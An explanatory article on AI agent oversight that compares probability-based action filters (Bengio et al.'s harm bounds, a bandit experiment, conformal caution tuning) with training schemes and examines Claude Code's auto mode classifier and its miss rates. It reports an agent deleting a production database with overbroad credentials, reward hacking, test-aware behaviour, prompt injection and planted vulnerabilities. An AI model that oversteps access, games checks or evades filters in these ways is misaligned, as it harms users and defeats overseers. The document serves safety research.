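# Predictive action filters compared with debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision

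## Two places to oversee an AI agent: before it acts and while it is trained

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, to complete a task. Its developers can guard against harmful actions at two points. During training, they can shape the agent to propose good actions. Once the agent is in use, they can add an action filter, a separate system that checks each proposed action before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong supervision are training schemes. A predictive oversight layer is an action filter that decides based on the predicted probability that an action leads to harm.

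### Agents, actions and training signals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an agent as an AI that can plan toward goals, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Most current agents consist of a language model plus "scaffolding", the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for the tools (memory, a web browser, a computer interface) and the code that connects them to the model. An action is one use of a tool, such as a command, an e-mail or a call to a cloud provider. The model produces the action as text, and the scaffolding carries it out. An action filter operates between these two steps.

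The model's proposals depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model learns from a training signal, which consists of labels that give the right answer to a question or rewards that score an answer the model has already given. In the training schemes, this signal comes from a judge, either a person or a weaker model, whose verdict counts as the measure of success.

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system, including how to judge work the overseer could not do. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that much of this research uses oversight to produce training signals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the term more loosely for a method that works at deployment. It scores an agent's candidate actions and falls back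 on a safe default when enough overseers object. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Safety plans often separate these two stages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for two lines of defense against misaligned systems. The first is to try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, and the second is to limit the damage while the model runs, in case the training failed.

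### The two formulas

Write θ for the agent's parameters. A training scheme does this:

> choose θ to maximize E[ J(x, y) ], where x ~ D and y ~ π(· | x, θ)

Here x is a task and D is the collection of tasks on which the agent trains. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to every response y that the agent could produce, given the task and the parameters. J(x, y) is the judge's numerical verdict on the response, and E is the average over tasks and responses. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average verdict. This is a version of the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, which Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, write as an expected sum of rewards over time, with the judge's verdict in place of the reward. If the signal consists of labels, J measures how well the response matches the label. The formula reflects what actually happens in the world only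 so far as the judge can see it.

An action filter leaves θ alone:

> run a only if P(H = 1 | h, a) ≤ C

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter, called a guardrail, that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. The estimate comes from a predictor, a model that outputs probabilities for statements about the world and takes no actions itself. In the notation used here, a is the action the agent has just proposed, and the history h contains the instruction, the earlier actions and what the agent has observed so far. H equals 1 if harm follows and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability the predictor assigns to harm. The paper leaves the meaning of harm open, as long as each outcome either counts as harm or does not.

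The threshold applies to one action at a time, so small risks can add up over many actions. Suppose C is 0.01 and an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent true risk of 1%. The filter passes all of them, and the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A lower C reduces misses (harmful actions that the filter lets through) but increases false alarms (harmless actions that it blocks). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats this balance between security and usefulness as critical for guardrails in general.

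Real filters can usually do more than allow or block an action. The guardrails that *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes can block an action, rewrite it or escalate it. The filter in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to block an action that looks immediately hazardous and hold one when risk has built up over the preceding steps. The task can also continue after a block. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail sends back a short explanation and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The filter may therefore have to check several versions of the same bad action during one task.

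The two stages also allow very different amounts of time. During training, a judge can spend an afternoon on one response, or wait to see how the task turned out. A filter has to answer while the agent waits and before anyone knows the outcome. Lin and colleagues report that their filter takes an average of 25 milliseconds per check, and that filters that run a language model over the whole history often take several seconds per step.

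### An agent with orders to cut storage costs

Take a company whose agent manages its servers, and suppose that a manager tells the agent to cut storage costs.

In variant A, the agent finds two backup folders with matching names and sizes, mistakes one for a duplicate and proposes to delete it. That folder holds the only backups of the customer database.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, based on founder Jer Crane's account, that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a credentials problem in a test environment, tried to fix it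 without being asked, and used an access token with far broader permissions than the token's purpose required. The call required no confirmation. The backups were lost because they were on the same storage volume as the data, and the most recent restore point was months old.

Afterwards the agent listed assumptions it had not verified, which the press called a confession. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model's explanation of its output may not describe how it produced that output. Crane also mentioned a case even closer to variant A, reported only secondhand in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. A user told an agent to find duplicate articles, then saw a dissertation, system files and personal data disappear.

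In variant B the agent lowers the reported cost without changing what the company pays. The report includes only disks with a billing label, and the agent removes the label from half of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a documented parallel from programming, in which a model wrote "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

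Variant C takes three steps over a week. The company keeps full backups at two sites. The agent first stops copying new backups to the second site, because the first site has a complete set. It then deletes the older backups from the first site, because the second site still has those. Finally, it gives up the second site's disks, because nothing has written to them for days. Any one of these steps, taken alone from the starting position, would have reduced redundancy without losing any data. Together, they destroy every backup more than a week old.

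A filter that checks only the last step receives only a request to release idle disks, so the formula conditions on the history h as well as the action a. Lin and colleagues built their filter for this kind of case. In their example, an agent locates an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder. On benchmark sequences with long-range risks, the filter intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. In a trial with running agents, its safety rate was 72.92%, and the agents kept 90.38% of their task performance. The two safety figures measure different things, but the lower one comes from conditions closer to real use.

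### Six failures

The three variants stand for three kinds of failure, and an overseer of agents has to reckon with three more.

| Failure | What happens | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent causes harm without knowing that it will | Variant A |
| Reward hacking | The agent scores well on the measure of success without doing what people wanted | Variant B |
| Harm spread over many steps | Several actions together do damage that none does alone | Variant C |
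| Good behavior only while assessed | The agent behaves well under test and differently in real work | It spares the backups on a practice copy of the servers and deletes them on the live system |
| Misuse or injected instructions | A user asks for harm, or text that the agent reads contains harmful orders | A departing employee orders the deletion, or a line in a log file does |
| Error by the overseer itself | The judge rewards a bad response, or the filter misses a harmful action or blocks a harmless one | The checker also takes the backups for duplicates |

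Shah and colleagues set honest mistakes aside in their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them unlikely. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity at large, and PocketOS shows that a mistake can do a lot of damage without meeting that definition. Their remedies for mistakes do include "shields that verify the safety of AI actions", and an action filter is such a shield.

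A model that behaves well only while being assessed is hard to detect, because assessing it triggers the good behavior. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Apollo could not determine from these tests whether the model behaved worse elsewhere.

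Misuse and injected instructions share a row because in both cases the bad intent comes from a person outside the agent. A misuser gives the agent orders openly, whereas an attacker who injects instructions hides them in a web page, file or message that the agent will read during legitimate work. Neither route is unusual. The same research agenda cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production, and studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots.

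Different kinds of overseers make different errors. People tend to look for support for what they already believe, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight. Language models acting as judges favor answers because of their position or length, or because the judging model wrote them, according to work that Zhang and colleagues review. Predictors also make errors, and an agent may learn where they occur. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not found loopholes in the risk estimator.

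### The human-judgment bottleneck

An overseer can avoid some of these errors by taking more care, but not those that arise because the question is beyond what people can assess. The human-judgment bottleneck is the limit on an oversight scheme set by what people can correctly assess, even with help.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this limit of human supervision with AlphaGo, the Go program that surpassed the best human players. An ordinary player asked to rate AlphaGo's moves would mark down some of its best ones, and a program trained on those ratings would learn to play moves that look good to such a player. Speed also limits human supervision of agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that supervision does not scale easily when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

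The definition includes the words "even with help" because help moves the limit of what a person can judge. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who has to decide whether a long conference schedule is free of conflicts. Reading the whole schedule may take more attention than the organizer has, but comparing one requirement with the records is easy. If there are J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, however, the organizer has to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Each check is easy, but the total work has hardly shrunk. A schedule can at least be split into pieces that a person can check, and no one can promise that for a move in Go or a plan to rebuild a company's storage.

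In the training formula, the bottleneck is J, because the verdict is a human judgment or derives from one. In the filter formula, it could arise in H, because the predictor has to learn from somewhere what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues require a process that generates data about harm, rather than a safety rule written by the developer, and they leave building that process to future work.

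## Claude Code's auto mode: an action filter in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the developer before doing either. In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode, an action filter in which a language model handles most of those approvals. It was first available as a research preview on one plan, for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

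Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many permission prompts to stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post from March 25, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

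### How auto mode checks an action

Many actions never reach the classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, since neither changes anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and undo with version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, users' own rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier runs. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run.

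The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent has issued. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. In the filter formula, the classifier gets the history h without the agent's observations.

Because the classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or tool results, it cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job the user never named looked the name up or invented it. When Anthropic tried restoring this information, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The classifier had the fewest misses when given commands alone, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. By August, Anthropic had restored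 a few selected facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is going to a public or a private site.

The check has a fast stage and a reasoning stage. In the fast stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether the action runs. At launch, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the agent used a different model. A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them, but it only attaches a warning.

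When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a block.

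### Published error rates

Anthropic's engineering post gives results for three test sets.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the fast stage has flagged. It can unblock those actions but can't block any others, so it reduces false alarms and also lets through more actions that should have been blocked.

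Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is also the least certain one. The post doesn't say how many of the 52 actions the filter missed. Nine misses would be 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. However, the percentages may be averages over several runs, because the fast stage's 6.6% does not correspond to any whole number of cases out of 52. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, since Anthropic included an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. The 5.7% comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic generated those attempts for the test.

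In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the operation as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but the classifier treated the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

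Other harmful actions get through because the classifier never checks them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the target or scope unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, agents in that test often edited files when the command-line tool they expected was missing. As a result, the classifier did not check 93 (36.8%) of the actions that changed something, because work inside the project folder is exempt.

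### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

What these rates mean in use depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The share is an assumption, chosen for the arithmetic. At the published rates for overeager actions and ordinary traffic, the filter then produces:

> misses: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, or about 2
>
> false alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The filter blocks about 48 actions, of which only about 8 are harmful. It stops just one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, about 98% of the blocks would be mistakes. The uncertainty about the 17% matters less here, because the expected number of misses stays between about 1 and 3.

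In the same calculation, the fast stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss fewer than one of the ten harmful actions. Adding the reasoning stage removes about 800 of those false alarms but lets through roughly one more harmful action. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the action overwrites a scratch file, but not if it deletes a customer database. The error rates count either one as a single miss.

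This is also why a block goes back to the agent first. A person who had to review every block would see 40 false alarms for 8 real dangers, and would soon start approving those actions without checking them too. When a false alarm goes to the agent, it usually just has to make one more attempt.

### The comparison with human approvers

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be the default because people do worse at reviewing permission prompts. The company, which sells the product, commissioned and published the main study behind this claim. A research firm it hired recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester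 approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The two sets of refusals also overlapped heavily. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved. It missed 116, of which testers refused 6, so both let through the other 110. A second check by someone who is clicking through prompts therefore adds almost nothing, since these testers would have caught only those 6 if they had reviewed what the filter allowed.

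The gap is too large to be chance, but the conditions favored the classifier. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The dangerous commands were also obvious, whereas the overeager actions in the March test were hard to judge because the answer depended on what the user had agreed to. The published results give no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a reviewer who refused every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The study also compared the classifier with people clicking through approvals as they ordinarily do. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

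Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Written rules in place of a forecast

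Auto mode's classifier applies a written policy to an action. It checks the action against more than 20 block rules, covering such things as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and searching for usable credentials. It then checks for an exception, and finally for whether the user authorized this particular action. Because the classifier does not estimate the probability of harm, auto mode is not a predictive oversight layer.

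The policy would probably stop the agent told to cut storage costs from deleting the supposed duplicate folder, because "cut storage costs" does not name the folder and the deletion is irreversible. But the classifier does not receive the folder listing, so it could not detect that the folder held the only backups. It would block the deletion of a true duplicate for the same reasons.

Human judgment therefore enters through the rules. Anthropic's staff decided which kinds of action are dangerous, and customers add their own rules. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If no rule covers a dangerous action, the classifier can block it only by generalizing from another rule.

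Anthropic tells the classifier to judge the real effect of a command, including the contents of any script the agent has just written. But the classifier doesn't receive the contents of a script that was already in the project, because they would appear only in the tool results that Anthropic removes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A file of build instructions in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command removes temporary files in one project and source code in another.

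To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a matching task in which the tool is harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then replaced its classifier with a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a language model what changed, and keeps or undoes the result. Harm fell to 6.9%. Both setups used an OpenAI model to judge the commands and a GLM model as the agent, so the 62.7% does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison does isolate the value of seeing a command's effects, because everything else stayed the same.

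In a test outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues also had the model predict each command's effects from the command and the files it refers to, without running anything. This cut harm to 3.9%, compared with 7.8% when the model saw the actual effects, a difference of about four tasks. But the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it used predictions, compared with 1.0% when it used observed effects. In this test, prediction prevented harm about as well as observation did but blocked far more of the harmless twins. However, a trial run is not always possible, because an e-mail or a call to a cloud provider can't be rolled back.

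### The case for a sandbox

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objects to relying on a model for this job at all. Language models are non-deterministic (they can give different answers to the same input), so no one can guarantee that a given attack will fail. Willison would rather run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where fixed rules limit which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can reach. He also points out that the written policy's default exceptions let the agent install packages that a project already lists, which could include one that an attacker has tampered with.

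Anthropic accepts that sandboxes are safe but objects to the upkeep. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that manages storage must also be able to delete storage, and even a well-maintained sandbox that permits deletion does not distinguish a duplicate folder from the only backup. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A classifier makes harmful actions inside the sandbox less likely, and the sandbox caps the damage when the classifier is wrong.

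Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode with injected instructions, and none succeeded. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves provided nearly all the resistance in this test, so the filter had almost nothing to stop. A two-week trial with Apollo Research tested the filter's classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

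In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He noted that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and asked for independent confirmation of the results on injected instructions. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he wrote that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a successful attack on the filter. Both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials that the agents can access. Anthropic also recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode, and in August it still told users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

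## The exploding-bandit experiment: deciding when to block an action

Unlike auto mode, a predictive oversight layer depends on an estimated probability of harm. Nobody knows the true probability, because that would require a complete and correct theory of how the world works. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a filter can still keep the true risk below a limit using only quantities a model can estimate from data.

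### A committee of theories

In a thought experiment, each member of a committee of wise people holds a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. To judge a proposed action, the committee could average its members' estimates of harm. This works if most members agree with the correct theory. But if only the member with the correct theory predicts harm, the average may be low enough for the committee to permit a harmful action.

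The committee could instead act on the highest estimate. The correct estimate cannot exceed the highest one, so the true risk is never above the number the committee uses. In practice, though, some theory will predict disaster from almost any action, and a committee that listened to all of them would permit nothing. The filter therefore has to consider how plausible each theory is. Its measure of plausibility is the posterior, the probability of a theory once the data have been taken into account:

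> P(τ | Z) ∝ P(τ) × P(Z | τ)

Here τ is a theory, Z is the data, and P(τ) is the prior, the theory's probability before any data. P(Z | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the agent told to cut storage costs proposes to delete a folder, and the filter's harm threshold C is 0.05. The numbers below are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
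|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is an exact duplicate | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| The folder is an outdated copy | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0032 |
| The folder holds the only backup | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

The average estimate of harm is the sum of the products, 0.04, so a filter that averages permits the deletion. A cautious filter uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. That is the only-backup theory, whose estimate of 0.90 is far above the threshold, so the cautious filter blocks the deletion.

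More evidence can change this. Suppose the agent compares the two folders file by file, and the result is 100 times more likely under either of the other theories than under the only-backup theory. The posterior of the only-backup theory then falls to about 0.0004. The outdated-copy theory now has the largest product. Its estimate of 0.02 is below the threshold, so the cautious filter permits the deletion.

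### The two harm bounds

The first bound covers independent data, where each observation comes separately from the same source, like repeated rolls of one die. With enough such data, the true theory τ* ends up with a higher posterior than any other. From then on:

> P(H = 1 | h, a, τ*) ≤ P(H = 1 | h, a, τ̃)
>
> where τ̃ is the theory that maximizes P(τ | Z) × P(H = 1 | h, a, τ)

The true risk of an action is no higher than the estimate of the cautious theory τ̃. By the definition of τ̃, its posterior multiplied by its harm estimate is at least as large as the same product for τ*. Since the posterior of τ̃ is no larger than that of τ*, its harm estimate must be at least as large. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the proof does not give the amount, so a developer cannot tell when that point has been reached.

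An agent's data are not independent, because what it observes depends on what it did earlier. The true theory may then never reach the top of the ranking, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any small number δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. The second bound uses this fact. The filter ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps S(α). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step:

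> P(H = 1 | h, a, τ*) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | h, a, τ) among the theories in S(α)
>
> provided that α < δ × P(τ*)

The true risk is no higher than the worst estimate from any theory that is still plausible. The caution parameter α sets which theories count as plausible, and a lower α means more caution. In the folder example, before the files are compared, an α of 0.03 keeps all three theories and blocks the deletion, while an α of 0.1 drops the only-backup theory and permits the deletion.

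Both bounds assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior, meaning that the filter considers it. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin. Suppose the filter considers only two theories, one that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other that it does so 30% of the time. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

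### Ten arms and a hidden reward vector

To test the bounds, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit, a standard trial-and-error learning problem modeled on a slot machine with several arms. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden reward vector of 10 zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and random noise raises or lowers each actual reward. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible vectors, updates its beliefs after every pull, and favors arms with higher expected rewards.

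If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the filter rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four filters at several thresholds.

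| Filter | Estimate that it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low C, frequent deaths at higher C |
| Cautious, independent-data bound | Estimate of the theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Cautious, dependent-data bound | Highest estimate in S(α) | Depends on α |
| "Cheating" | True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |

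The cheating filter knows the hidden vector, so the agent's deaths at C = 0.1 come from the threshold, which permits any pull with a risk of up to 10%, rather than from bad estimates. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the agent would die within 25 pulls in 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, of episodes.

A developer can calculate C from the level of safety they want over a whole task. To keep the risk of death at 5% over 25 equally risky steps, C has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/25), or about 0.002. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions, the same calculation gives about 0.000005, or one in 200,000. Checking that a predictor is accurate at such low probabilities would take a very large number of recorded actions.

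In the dependent-data filter, α controls a trade-off between deaths and reward. With α near 1, the filter keeps only the top few theories and rejects almost nothing. The agent gets more reward but dies often, and at C = 0.1 it dies so early that its total reward starts to fall. With α near 0, the filter keeps many theories, and at least one usually predicts an explosion, so it rejects almost every arm, even at higher thresholds. The agent survives but gets little reward. At intermediate values of α, the filter performs much like plain averaging, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward.

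The guarantee is also useful only when α is very small in this setting. Each vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the bound provides no guarantee. In a separate run without a filter or explosions, the highest estimate in S(α) was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But when α was large, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 0.5. The high overall success rate came from the safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

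### Obstacles outside the simulation

The bandit is a favorable case because the true vector is always among the candidates and a computer can check all 1,024 of them. Bengio and colleagues list several problems that a working filter would have to solve, starting with overcaution. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, so the filter would keep blocking them. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior to the agent.

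Computation is another obstacle. No one can list every theory about a company's servers, and the filter has to find the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly. They also want bounds that work with partial theories, like the brief scenarios of what could go wrong that people imagine before a risky decision. People usually describe harm in ordinary language, so the predictor would also have to turn an ambiguous sentence into the variable H. Even then, it might learn to predict whether harm is recorded instead of whether it occurs.

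A neural network would only approximate the quantities in the bounds, and its errors could make a dangerous action look safe. An agent could learn to exploit these errors. If training rewards the agent for completing tasks with the filter running, training will reinforce any action that gets through because the network underestimates its risk. The bounds don't protect against this because they assume exact posteriors.

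### Setting caution from observed harm

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati adjust the level of caution during use according to how often harm has occurred, without relying on any theories or priors. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that set error limits from observed mistakes without assuming how the data arise.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers also scores every option, and the method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default. This sum is the penalty Δ. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

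> U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, the method observes the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. It then updates the level of caution:

> new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − r)

Here r is the harm rate the developer will accept, and η is the step size. With r = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action and 19 harmless ones therefore leave λ unchanged, which corresponds to a harm rate of 5%.

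The guarantee is that after t + 1 actions, starting from caution level λ₀:

> average loss ≤ r + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

λ̄ is the level of caution at which the agent always chooses the default. Once λ reaches λ̄, harm stops and λ falls again, so λ can never climb much higher. Since harm pushes λ up, this ceiling also limits how much harm can occur beyond the target rate. The excess shrinks toward zero as the number of actions grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires a default that never causes harm, overseers who give every other action at least a slightly different score from the default, and accurate reports of what happened.

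Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security vulnerability in the high-effort patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each instance saw only four random files from the project for context. The low-effort patch, which never had a planted vulnerability, was the default.

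| Setting | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its target rates or below them, but the overseers contributed little. An agent that ignored the overseers and used the high-effort patch for a random one in 11 issues, and the default for the rest, would deploy vulnerable patches about 5% of the time and solve about 13.5% of the issues. With the ten overseers, the agent solved 14.3%, or about two more issues out of 300. The update rule reaches the target rate even when the overseers are poor at spotting vulnerabilities, because it can always use the default more often, but the agent then solves fewer issues.

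The method's advantage was clearer when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged high-effort patches from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a 5% target. After the change, their method deployed vulnerable patches 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adapted. They also tested the method on text-based adventure games with labeled ethical violations. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward, while a 5% target reduced them to 6.2% but cut the reward by about a quarter.

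In real use, reports of harm may be late or wrong. A bounded delay only slows the method, and random errors average out. A judge that consistently overlooks one kind of harm is a bigger problem, because the true rate can stay above the target indefinitely. The method also learns only from harm that has already happened. If an agent deletes the only customer database, raising λ afterwards does not restore it. Overman and Bayati therefore say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

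### Filters that simulate consequences

Other recent filters use a world model to try to predict how an action will change the agent's surroundings before the action runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model. Given a proposed action, it describes the immediate result and the likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists any written safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises both the action and its plan.

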